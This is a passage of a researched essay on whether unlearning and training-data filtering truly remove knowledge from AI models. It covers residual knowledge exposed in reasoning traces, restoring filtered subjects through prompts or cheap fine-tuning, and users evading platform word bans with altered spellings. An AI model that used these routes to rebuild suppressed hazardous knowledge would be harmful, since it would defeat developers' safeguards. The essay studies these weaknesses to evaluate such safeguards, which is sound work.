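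The same researchers propose a method called NEDS, which suppresses the target while training the model to keep ten closely related facts. On Llama it scored 1.00 on direct and multi-step questions and 0.73 on reversed ones, while the score for facts the model should keep fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. But the researchers chose distant facts for that last score because they couldn't lead back to the target, so it doesn't show what happened to the supporting facts. If the related facts that NEDS protects include Camila's husband and the child's father, a user could still ask for them separately and deduce the target.

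In the question about Camila, the facts about her husband and the child's father lead to the forgotten fact. Many of the questions in these benchmarks instead ask what follows from a forgotten fact, which is a link in the chain, as in the example of Louis Joseph. A model that correctly answers "Europe" may still have the fact about France in its weights, may have learned the continent separately, or may be guessing from the man's name. None of these is reassembly from harmless parts. In elimination questions, the alternatives they rule out may also give away much of the answer. Residual knowledge is the likelier explanation for many of the correct answers, as it is for the red car that an image generator still draws after someone has erased "car".

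### Can the model combine the facts unaided?

To name Camila's child without help, a model has to recall who her husband is and then recall whose father he is. Researchers call this a *two-hop question* because it takes two facts to answer. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning turned off, so they had to answer immediately. Although the models knew every fact involved, they answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of questions that required four or more facts. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with irrelevant facts, the models combined up to three of them correctly at least 94% of the time.

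A current model will almost certainly infer the forgotten fact if a person copies the supporting facts into its prompt, but it will often fail to connect them if they are only in its weights. When a test of deep unlearning supplies these facts, a person has already picked them out for the model, so the test measures something closer to reintroduction than to unaided recomposition.

Smaller models have even more trouble. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on as many as a trillion tokens, could state a person's birth year almost perfectly when asked directly. When they first had to work out silently which person the question was about, most were close to random guessing. Only the largest standard models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came before the question. None of the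 models in the EDU-RELAT experiment had more than 8 billion weights, so they may rarely have been able to make the deductions the rules allowed.

The order in which a model processes information may be part of the reason. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small models on artificial facts and asked them two-hop questions whose middle link, like Camila's husband, had never appeared in a two-hop example. A standard model answered almost none of them. They also built models that run through their layers twice and feed the middle link into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When one of these designs was trained in the usual way, on every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

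Ordinary models can supply the middle link in a similar way when they reason in writing. A model can write down the name of Camila's husband, then use that text to find the child. Most leading models can now reason in writing before they answer, so tests with reasoning turned off probably understate what they can deduce. Even with reasoning turned off, a success rate of 37 to 64% would be far too high for a developer who needs a fact to stay forgotten.

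*ShadowBench* (2026) shows how written reasoning can reveal what an edited model still knows. After researchers trained a model to forget Elon Musk, its direct answers about him quickly got worse, but its reasoning on indirect questions still named him. The researchers also told a Qwen3 model not to mention the person's name in its reasoning on 50 indirect questions it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. The 100% partly reflects how they chose the questions, and the instruction may have disrupted the reasoning in other ways. Still, the model seems to have used the name to reach many of its answers. Since it could still produce the name, this is evidence of residual knowledge, which developers would miss if they tested only the final answers.

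These benchmarks compare edited models with their earlier versions rather than with a retrained control. For Camila, the control would be a model trained on all of EDU-RELAT except the fact about her child and any restatement of it. A tester could ask this model who the child is, both with and without letting it write out its reasoning.

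## Can a model infer what was left out of its training data?

A control model trained without any statement of who Camila's child is has no stored answer to recover. If it names the child without help in the prompt, it must have inferred the answer from its other training data. A model that never saw the target therefore gives the cleanest test of recomposition, as long as nothing about the target slipped in. Some researchers run this test by giving a model scattered clues and asking for the conclusion. Others filter an entire field out of the training data and measure what the model can still do there.

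### Finding Paris from distances

A developer can delete every sentence that states a dangerous fact, but many harmless documents may still contain clues to it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can put such clues together. The researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and then *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that is, trained the finished model a little further. Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place, and none revealed which city a code stood for.

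A single distance places a city somewhere on a large circle. Circles around two known cities usually cross at two points, and a third circle shows which point is right. The researchers made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances. The model therefore had to combine many examples, and it got about 5,000 for each coded city.

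The researchers then asked the model for the city's name, its country and a typical food. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Over ten training runs with different code names, it named the right city 56% of the time. When choosing among five foods, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% by chance. Treutlein and colleagues call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model infers something from many training examples and uses it when none of them is in the prompt.

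A model could also name Paris correctly if it tended to answer "Paris" whatever the code. To check for this, the researchers measured how often the model gave each city when asked about randomly chosen codes. A model that ignored the code and guessed among the five cities would be right about 20% of the time, so 56% is well above chance. The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned. It did no better than chance, which suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the cities during training and not while answering.

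The method failed on less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even when its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

p(city | distances) is proportional to p(distances | city) × p(city).

The distances favour Ankara, but the model can still answer Istanbul if its initial preference for that city is strong enough. Ankara and Istanbul are about as far apart as London and Paris, which the model could tell apart because both are famous. Treutlein and colleagues chose their five cities with this in mind, so the 56% applies to answers the model was already inclined to give. A fact a developer has filtered out is probably more like Ankara, because it appears rarely or never in the training data.

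GPT-3.5 also learned simple arithmetic functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and could often write down their definitions. It struggled with more complex functions, and when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. Even so, the researchers thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to be dangerous.

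The model in the city experiment also had prior knowledge of Paris, including its location, language and food, so it only had to infer the link between the city and a code. If a developer filters out a whole field, the model may have to construct the missing concepts rather than identify ones it already knows.

### Two facts that models couldn't combine

Hu, Gao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024). They invented people with birth years from 1991 to 2010 and fine-tuned five models, the largest with 13 billion weights, until each could recall more than 90% of the facts. They then asked questions whose answers followed from two of those facts. For example, if X was born in 2000 and X was born in the same year as Y, when was Y born? The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 2 13B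 answered correctly.

| What the model had to infer | Random guessing | Facts only in the training data | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, from both birth years | 50.0 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| A person's birth year, from someone born in the same year | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Whether two people share a birth year, from a third person | 50.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

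The model could make these inferences easily when the facts were in its prompt, but not when it had only learned them in training. Putting both facts next to each other in the training text hardly helped. Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write down the relevant facts before answering. This raised its score to 93.5% on the first task, but to only 7.5% on the second.

The model failed the second task because it never recalled who shared a birth year with the person it was asked about. The training text stated the relation from X to Y, but the questions started from Y, and language models often can't reverse a relation they learned in one direction. Part of the failure therefore comes from the direction of the questions, not from an inability to combine facts.

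The two studies also gave the models different kinds of evidence. Treutlein and colleagues provided thousands of examples that all pointed to one familiar city, whereas each conclusion in the birth-year experiment depended on two particular facts about people the model had never heard of. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that familiarity matters. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real. The harmless facts around a filtered subject are real, and many documents may repeat them, so the failures with invented people give developers little reassurance.

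### What newer models can infer

The models in these experiments are old, and later ones are better at combining real facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, but its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse, so progress wasn't steady.

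Evans (2026) acknowledges in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that researchers often don't know whether a model reasoned its way to such an answer or memorised it. They therefore look for questions that probably appear nowhere in the training data, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

A model can also use the same process to reach false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, taught new facts to five language models and found that the models linked concepts whether or not they were causally related. For example, a model that learns about several left-handed people from one town might conclude that the next person from that town is left-handed too. So a model that answers a question about a filtered subject may not have recovered the missing knowledge, and a tester has to check whether the answer is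 correct.

The mechanism may be simpler than the term "reasoning" suggests. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) re-examined several tasks from earlier research and reproduced the effect by training only a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity. If something similar happened in the city experiment, fine-tuning may mostly have pushed the code name toward a city the model already knew. That would fit the experiment's success with Paris and its failure with Ankara, but it wouldn't explain how a model could rebuild a field it had never studied.

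### What filtered models can still do

Filtering experiments come closer to a developer's actual problem because they change what a model learns from the start. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering weapons-related biology out of the training data. It compared a strict keyword filter with a lighter version that, in the last stage of training, restored flagged documents that a small classifier had classified as harmless. Screening the documents used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

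The filtered models did about as poorly on questions about the hazardous material as models with the best safeguards added after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The ordinary biology left in the data wasn't enough for these models to infer what had been removed. However, the researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so they probably removed some of the harmless parts along with the target. A narrower filter would leave more of those parts for a model to learn from.

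When they fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, in a later study of filtering, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming that someone already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

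O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so they couldn't show whether larger models are better at inferring what was removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from a few words about medicine in a document about something else. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

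The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered.

Here C_filtered is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering, which replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. Token filtering was also ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

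The filtered models could still recognise medical questions. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse such questions, those with token filtering learned to do so better than the unfiltered model. A model can therefore identify a subject while knowing very little about it.

The filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though much more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Some of what helps a model predict medical text must therefore come from other subjects, or from medical words that the filter missed. The slowdown measures the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which can grow while both improve, so a growing slowdown doesn't show that larger models are no better at inferring what is missing.

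The protein study gives a clearer measure of this partial improvement. A *protein language model* learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as an ordinary language model learns from words. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the ranking of the predicted effects with the ranking from laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

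Between the smallest and the largest model, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore achieved about 36% of the improvement, compared with 99% for other proteins. Of all the results from these filtering studies, the 36% is probably the closest to a model inferring what it never saw, since general patterns in proteins seem to help it with viral ones. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%), and this version of the filter kept non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so some of the improvement may come from them.

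The filter also affected virus families unevenly. One family accounted for most of the loss in the largest model, while predictions for some others hardly changed. An average over a whole field can therefore hide areas where a filter does almost nothing.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took more computing for larger models, but cost at most about $80 even for the largest. The recovery isn't evidence of recomposition, because fine-tuning supplies the material that the filter removed.

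### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

Someone who can't retrain a model may still be able to explain the missing subject to it. Shumailov and colleagues' toy world, in which a user redefines a tiger with one sentence about a big, striped cat, is an example of what they call *ununlearning*. If M is the original model, M′ the model without the target, and x a question about the target, there may be some added text c for which

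M′(c + x) ≈ M(x).

The weights of M′ don't change. The model uses c through *in-context learning*, its ability to perform a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt. This works even if M′ never learned about the target, so perfect filtering can't rule it out.

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into *axioms*, such as "striped", and *theorems*, such as "tiger", which combine several axioms. Nobody has a complete list of either for a real model, so a developer can't easily predict what the model can infer from the knowledge that remains.

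They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. Such filters have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. A developer could instead teach the model that certain knowledge is off limits, but would have to foresee each kind of misuse. A refusal can also confirm to a malicious user that an idea is worth pursuing.

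This problem is more serious the less the user has to supply. The sentence about the tiger is short, and the model provides everything else. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the supplied passages contained the answers. The filtered models' good scores show that they could use a passage about an unfamiliar subject, but don't show whether they could rebuild the subject from a hint. Someone who has such a passage already has much of the information, although a model might help them understand it, and a search tool could find the passage for them. A test that gradually shortened the supplied text would show how much of the missing knowledge the model can provide by itself.

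The same problem affects privacy. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, describes a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps data about many similar people. A user enters public information about that person, such as an address, and asks about their health. The model may combine the prompt with patterns learned from the others and reveal something sensitive, even though the developer fully complied with the deletion request.

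### Mickey Mouse and other leftovers

The image generator CommonCanvas draws Mickey Mouse without having trained on unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, so it may appear to have reassembled a character it had never seen. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its developers trained it on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, less than 3% of the number in LAION, the web collection they used for comparison. People rated the largest version about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2.

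But the developers had selected pictures by licence, not content, and some of the personal photographs showed Mickey, as Cooper and colleagues point out. The model therefore didn't need to assemble him from mice, gloves and red shorts. The link to his name may have come from the captions. Most of the pictures had none, so the developers generated them with another model, which may have recognised Mickey from its own training. This makes CommonCanvas a case of incomplete filtering. To test for recomposition, someone would have to remove every recognisable picture of Mickey, including toys and costumes, and train the model again.

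Removing every picture that shows a target from training data is difficult. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to train an image generator without any art. The researchers started with a collection of photographs, some of which showed tapestries, logos or sculptures. They removed pictures whose captions contained certain keywords, then used CLIP to find and remove others that resembled art. In samples of 10,000 pictures, the number containing art fell by 77%, from 315 to 72. At the remaining rate, a million pictures would still include about 7,200 with art in them. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, about ten pictures of an otherwise missing combination were enough for a model to start learning it.

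Leftovers like these are easy to mistake for evidence of recomposition. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, show that CommonCanvas can also draw SpongeBob SquarePants, and describe him as absent from its training data. But the figure that shows this also includes a picture of him from the dataset. They also cite a language model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer a lot about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia. A summary of a novel describes the target directly, so this model wasn't assembling it from unrelated parts either.

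Alkhatib and colleagues use these cases to argue that developers should stop treating a retrained model as the standard for successful unlearning and set limits on outputs instead. Under their definition, a model must give acceptable answers with a probability of at least 1 − α on material it should keep, and must fail to do so with a probability of at least β on material it should forget. The developer chooses α and β. This would be useful to a company that only wants to keep SpongeBob out of its pictures, since it can measure how often he appears without working out why. But a developer who wants to fix the problem still needs to know the source, because a better filter would catch pictures that the first one missed but would not stop a model from assembling the character from harmless parts.

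The source could also matter in court. If an artist sues over a picture that resembles their work, the developer could retrain the model without that work and show that it still produces something similar. Cooper and colleagues argue that this wouldn't rule out the artist's work as the source, because other copies of it, or pictures based on it, may still be in the training data, as Mickey Mouse was in the holiday photographs.

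## What happened when platforms banned words?

Developers who filter training data often search for words that signal the target, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their list of biology terms. Social media companies have long moderated posts similarly, removing or hiding those that contain certain words. People can respond by using *coded language*, wording whose meaning is clear to its intended readers but not from its surface. Researchers call it *algospeak* when people use it to avoid automated moderation but still want a wide audience to understand them. A well-known example is "unalive", which means "kill". Several studies have examined what happens to a subject when a company restricts only its usual names.

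### Seventeen restricted tags

By May 2012, after press reports about blogs that glorified extreme thinness, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced measures against posts that promote eating disorders. Instagram's measures concerned *hashtags*, the searchable labels that users attach to posts. The company stopped showing search results for some tags, although users could still add them to posts. Other tags remained searchable, with a warning about graphic content and links to sources of help.

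Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, studied the aftermath using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. A follow-up on the same data, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), describes how the team found the posts. They couldn't search for the banned tags, so they started with nine related tags that Instagram had not restricted and noted which others people used in the same posts. After removing ambiguous tags and those about recovery, they used the remaining 72 to collect 6.5 million posts. Instagram had banned or attached a warning to 17 of the 200 most popular tags in this collection. The team searched for altered spellings of these 17, checked the results by hand, and found 672 variants, an average of about 40 per restricted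 tag, with 107 for one tag.

Use of the restricted tags fell. In *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, Chancellor says people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". Nearly half of the posts in the follow-up still contained one of the 17 original tags, but this figure includes posts from before the restrictions and posts with tags that only carried a warning, so it doesn't show how much use of the restricted tags fell.

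Posts with variant tags received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often. According to the announcement, the ban made the problem worse by increasing participation and support in these communities.

### Did the ban increase support?

The difference in likes and comments doesn't establish that the ban caused it, because the people who used variants may have differed from those who didn't. Suppose committed members of the community get an average of 30 likes per post and casual members get 20, whatever spelling they use. If committed members write 70% of the posts with variants and 30% of the posts with original tags, the averages are

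variants: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27 likes,

original tags: 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23 likes.

Posts with variants would then get 17% more likes, even though the spelling had no effect on anyone. These numbers are invented, but Stewart and colleagues did find that people who stayed in the community for at least ten weeks were somewhat more likely to use variants than people who left sooner.

Timing could also contribute to the difference. Variants became more common over the four years, so comparing them with the original tags partly means comparing later posts with earlier ones. And once Instagram had hidden a tag from search, fewer people would see new posts with that tag, so those posts would probably get fewer likes. That would widen the gap even if posts with the variants got no more likes than before.

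The follow-up addressed some of these problems by giving each member a separate baseline, so it compared posts by the same person. It also controlled for the date, topic and number of tags. Using a variant had no statistically significant link with likes or comments. More heavily altered spellings were associated with somewhat more likes, but not more comments. Because the model treated the use of a variant and the degree of alteration as separate factors, these results don't rule out an advantage for variants, but they weaken the claim that the ban raised support by as much as 30%.

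There is much better evidence that the restrictions changed how people spelled their tags. Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which hadn't restricted those tags. Of 4,043 tweets with an original or altered tag, 15% contained an altered one, compared with 52% of the Instagram posts. On Instagram, the share of posts with altered tags rose by 13 percentage points after April 2012, the estimated date of the restrictions. On Twitter, the change was about 3 points, which could have been chance. The two platforms had different users and the Twitter sample was small, but a general fashion for odd spellings should have affected both.

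The spellings on Instagram also moved further from the originals. The researchers measured this by *edit distance*, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. The distance from "kitten" to "sitting" is three, because two letters change and one is added. Variants at a distance of one were the most common overall, but most of the growth came from those at three or four.

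Newcomers drove this change. People in their first ten weeks used more heavily altered tags than established members, who tended to return to standard spellings over time. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Some may instead have been old members who had lost their accounts and wanted to avoid losing the new ones. If many were, the influx of new people was smaller than it appeared.

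### Fewer chance encounters

A ban could do some good even if it doesn't stop the most committed members. Someone who searches for a common word out of curiosity, or who only wants advice about dieting, may never see the posts the ban hides. The Instagram researchers counted posts, likes and comments, which can't show how many people searched for a restricted tag, found nothing and gave up.

Disguising a word may also reduce its audience. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a test of seven language models on 700 altered examples of COVID-19 misinformation. Heavier alteration made the examples harder to detect but also made the altered terms harder to understand. If people respond as the models did, each further change loses some readers. On Instagram, however, search partly removed this obstacle. According to Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, a search after the ban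 brought up dozens of similar terms that the company hadn't restricted. That may help explain how newcomers learned the more unusual spellings so quickly.

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that stricter platform rules help. It examined discussions of eating disorders in 2.6 million tweets, about 178,000 Reddit submissions and nearly 15,000 TikTok videos. TikTok blocked some searches and directed users to mental health resources, and in 2018 Reddit had closed forums that promoted eating disorders. Twitter did much less, and it had tightly connected communities that glorified anorexia and mostly shared each other's posts. Discussions on TikTok and Reddit focused more on recovery and had closer links to ordinary conversations about health and fitness. People found emotional support on all three platforms.

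Lerman and colleagues conclude that effective moderation reduces the harm that such communities do. Their results are consistent with this, but the platforms also differ in their users, design and the years the data cover. Reddit mainly closed whole forums, so its results aren't evidence for banning words. On TikTok, the researchers searched for videos using the same terms as on Twitter. If people who promoted eating disorders had switched to other terms, this search would have missed many of their videos and made TikTok look safer than it was. The researchers also analysed only the videos' descriptions and tags, not the videos themselves.

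A randomised experiment could separate the effect of a restriction from the other differences between platforms. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw fewer of these posts spent less time on the platforms. The experiment concerned abusive language rather than eating disorders, but it shows that hiding posts can change people's behaviour. A similar experiment with posts about extreme dieting could measure the benefit that the Instagram data can't show.

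Restricting searches probably achieves less now than in 2012, because many people no longer find posts by searching. TikTok opens with a stream of videos that a program selects for each user. In *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (2026), Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain review research that includes an analysis of more than a million videos from users' own feeds. People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos, such as by liking them, but TikTok was much more likely to show them such videos. The program seems to respond strongly to how long someone watches.

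In June 2025, under pressure from European regulators, TikTok blocked searches for a popular tag associated with extreme thinness. Little (2026), in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*, reports that TikTok continued to recommend videos promoting eating disorders to a test account run by Media Matters, a campaign group. Blocking the tag therefore didn't prevent all such recommendations, though a single account can't show how common they are.

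### Words that creators believe are banned

Instagram users could test whether a search for a tag still worked. On other platforms, people often have to guess which words will cause trouble, and they may avoid many that the platform doesn't restrict. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, studied this in Chinese captions from 200,913 videos on 96 YouTube channels that summarise films. At least 73 of the channels also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and were generally much more popular there. Most of the creators therefore probably wrote their captions with Douyin's rules in mind.

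These videos are useful for research because the narrator usually says the original word aloud while the caption shows an altered one. Zhao extracted the captions with a text-recognition program, had a language model suggest which words the creators had altered, and checked the suggestions by hand. The resulting dictionary contained 2,067 altered terms.

About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered term. Even on the most affected topics, creators left most words unaltered. The table gives the figures for five of the 15 topics.

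| Topic | Times altered | Share of all uses that were altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |

These figures are a lower bound for the videos in the sample. Zhao counted only Chinese characters replaced with Latin letters that indicate their pronunciation. Creators can also split up or leave out a sensitive word, or use an emoji or another expression, but a program can't reliably detect these methods. The dictionary also left out uncertain cases, and the count misses subjects that creators avoided altogether. The captions contained hardly any altered political terms, which Zhao attributes to creators staying away from politics because the penalties are too severe.

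The figures aren't a lower bound for Chinese social media in general, though. Zhao chose film summaries because they contain a lot of text and often deal with violence and sex. Videos about pets or cooking would probably contain far fewer altered words.

Creators of film summaries altered the words "most" and "first" more than 10,000 times. Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce this rule against merchants, but film summaries aren't usually advertisements. A vice president of Douyin has said that the restriction applies only to online selling and that many of the circulating lists of forbidden words are rumours.

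Zhao also ran a sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial programs that warn creators about sensitive terms. Between them, the programs flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered (36%). Most of the words they flagged were ones creators had left alone, so creators and the companies that sell them advice disagree about which words are risky.

Creators did seem to respond to rules they knew about. In the 498 videos containing their own advertisements, they altered words such as "most" and "first" 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% in other videos the same channels posted on the same day. They altered most other kinds of words less often in the videos with advertisements, and the overall rate in those videos was about 1.3 percentage points lower after adjusting for caption length and differences between channels.

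Zhao argues that creators' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms actually moderate, and that many creators don't trust the platforms' assurances. This is plausible, but the study has no record of Douyin's moderation decisions, and the company's denials aren't enough to show which beliefs are false. Whether or not the beliefs are accurate, creators upload the same video to several sites, so viewers on YouTube also read captions altered to satisfy Douyin.

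### Posts that broke no rule

Many people who use algospeak have nothing harmful to hide. In the summer of 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada about why they used it. Several taught sex education or made videos about sexual assault. Others discussed race, autism or life as a gay or transgender person. They generally believed that their videos followed TikTok's published rules, and used algospeak because they expected an automated system to misread them.

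One creator wrote the word "harassment" in an educational video about sexual assault, and TikTok removed the video for harassment. A sex educator lost a video with an anatomical diagram, but saw explicit videos by other people stay up. Another creator had to upload a video on gay and transgender issues 11 times before TikTok showed it to a wide audience. Creators also described removals they couldn't explain. They learned by trial and error, and some replaced ordinary words as a precaution.

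The interviews show that a filter that treats all coded language as a sign of bad intent would catch teachers and people seeking support. They can't show how much algospeak is harmless, because the researchers recruited people who already used it and excluded videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. The accounts also come only from creators, who may blame moderation for low viewership when the audience wasn't interested.

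Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studied the same practice, found that people of all backgrounds altered their words on TikTok, but those who most feared losing their audience were mainly from marginalised groups. Calhoun says in Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, so outsiders can't check how often the company suppresses posts from different groups.

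More is known about a ban at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The company used to remove every post that applied the Arabic word "shaheed" to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. The word is often translated as "martyr", but it has other meanings. Meta estimated that it probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. In March 2024, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds, found that the policy restricted free expression disproportionately.

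That July, Meta agreed to end the blanket ban. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024) quotes the new rule, which allows the word unless a post breaks another rule or contains at least one of three signals of violence. Moderators now have to consider what the rest of the post means. The old policy removed a very large number of posts, but that number didn't show how many had praised violence.

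### Counting the subject and not the word

Use of a banned word can fall because some people stop posting about the subject or because others keep discussing it in different words. Both groups include people whose posts were harmless. The following invented example starts with 1,000 posts that contain a word associated with eating disorders.

| What happens after the ban | Posts that promote eating disorders | Posts about recovery, news or advice |
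|---|---|---|
| The post still contains the word | 50 | 50 |
| The author uses other wording | 350 | 250 |
| The author doesn't post | 200 | 100 |
| Total before the ban | 600 | 400 |

The platform would record a 90% fall in the use of the word, from 1,000 posts to 100. But posts promoting eating disorders would fall by only a third, from 600 to 400, and the ban would also have prevented 100 harmless posts. Judging the ban by how often the word appears would therefore greatly overstate its benefit and miss the loss of harmless posts.

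To measure how much people still discuss the subject, a platform needs a sample of posts that doesn't depend on the banned word, and readers who understand how the community writes. It also needs to count how many people see the posts, since the main benefit of a ban may be that fewer people come across them by chance. Counting only posts that contain the banned word has the same weakness as testing an erased concept only with prompts that name it.

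Permitted words are no better guide to a post's content. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of recovery videos on TikTok, cites an analysis of 150 posts with a recovery tag. Some opened with images much like those in posts that glorify thinness, and others made light of symptoms. Conversely, Lerman and colleagues found that some misspelled tags on TikTok, possibly altered to avoid moderation, led to videos about recovery.

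Tags can also disappear while the content remains. In Purdue University's *Purdue Psychological Sciences undergraduate researcher examines how TikTok may amplify eating disorder content*, a student describes repeating a 2024 TikTok search in 2025. The tags from 2024 were gone, but the student found more eating-disorder content than before. One student's searches can't show that the total had grown, but anyone who had checked only the old tags would have concluded that the content was gone.

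## Can moderation systems recognise harm made from harmless parts?

A post can also be hurtful when every word and picture in it is acceptable by itself. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) tests whether software can recognise such cases, using a collection of *memes*, which are pictures with a short text laid over them. One example in the paper, milder than anything in the dataset, is a picture of a skunk with the caption "Love the way you smell today". The picture just shows an animal and the caption is a compliment, but together they make an insult, so a platform can't prevent such posts by banning particular pictures or phrases.

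For each hateful meme, the researchers' annotators tried to make *benign confounders*, near-copies made harmless by changing one part. They could keep the skunk picture and change the caption to "Skunks have a very particular smell", or keep the original caption and change the picture to roses. A detector that has learned to flag either the skunk or the original caption on its own will wrongly flag one of these harmless versions.

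### Scoring each part separately

A detector could score the picture and the caption separately and add the two scores. The invented example below adds a second caption to show why this can fail.

| Picture | "Love the way you smell today" | "You smell nothing like this" |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | Unkind | Kind |
| Roses | Kind | Unkind |

Suppose the detector flags a meme if its total score is above a threshold t. To catch both unkind memes, it needs

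skunk + "Love" > t and roses + "Nothing" > t,

so the four scores must add up to more than 2t. To leave both kind memes alone, it needs

skunk + "Nothing" ≤ t and roses + "Love" ≤ t,

so the same four scores must add up to 2t or less. Both can't be true, and the detector will get at least one of the four memes wrong however it chooses its scores. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) describes models that add scores in this way as nothing more than a group of classifiers that each read one part.

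The argument works only if two of the combinations are unkind. If only the skunk with the original caption were unkind, the detector could give one point to the skunk and one to "Love the way you smell today", and flag any meme with two points. A hateful meme and its two confounders have this same structure. A detector that uses only one part therefore can't separate the hateful meme from both confounders, but one that scores each part separately and adds the scores sometimes can.

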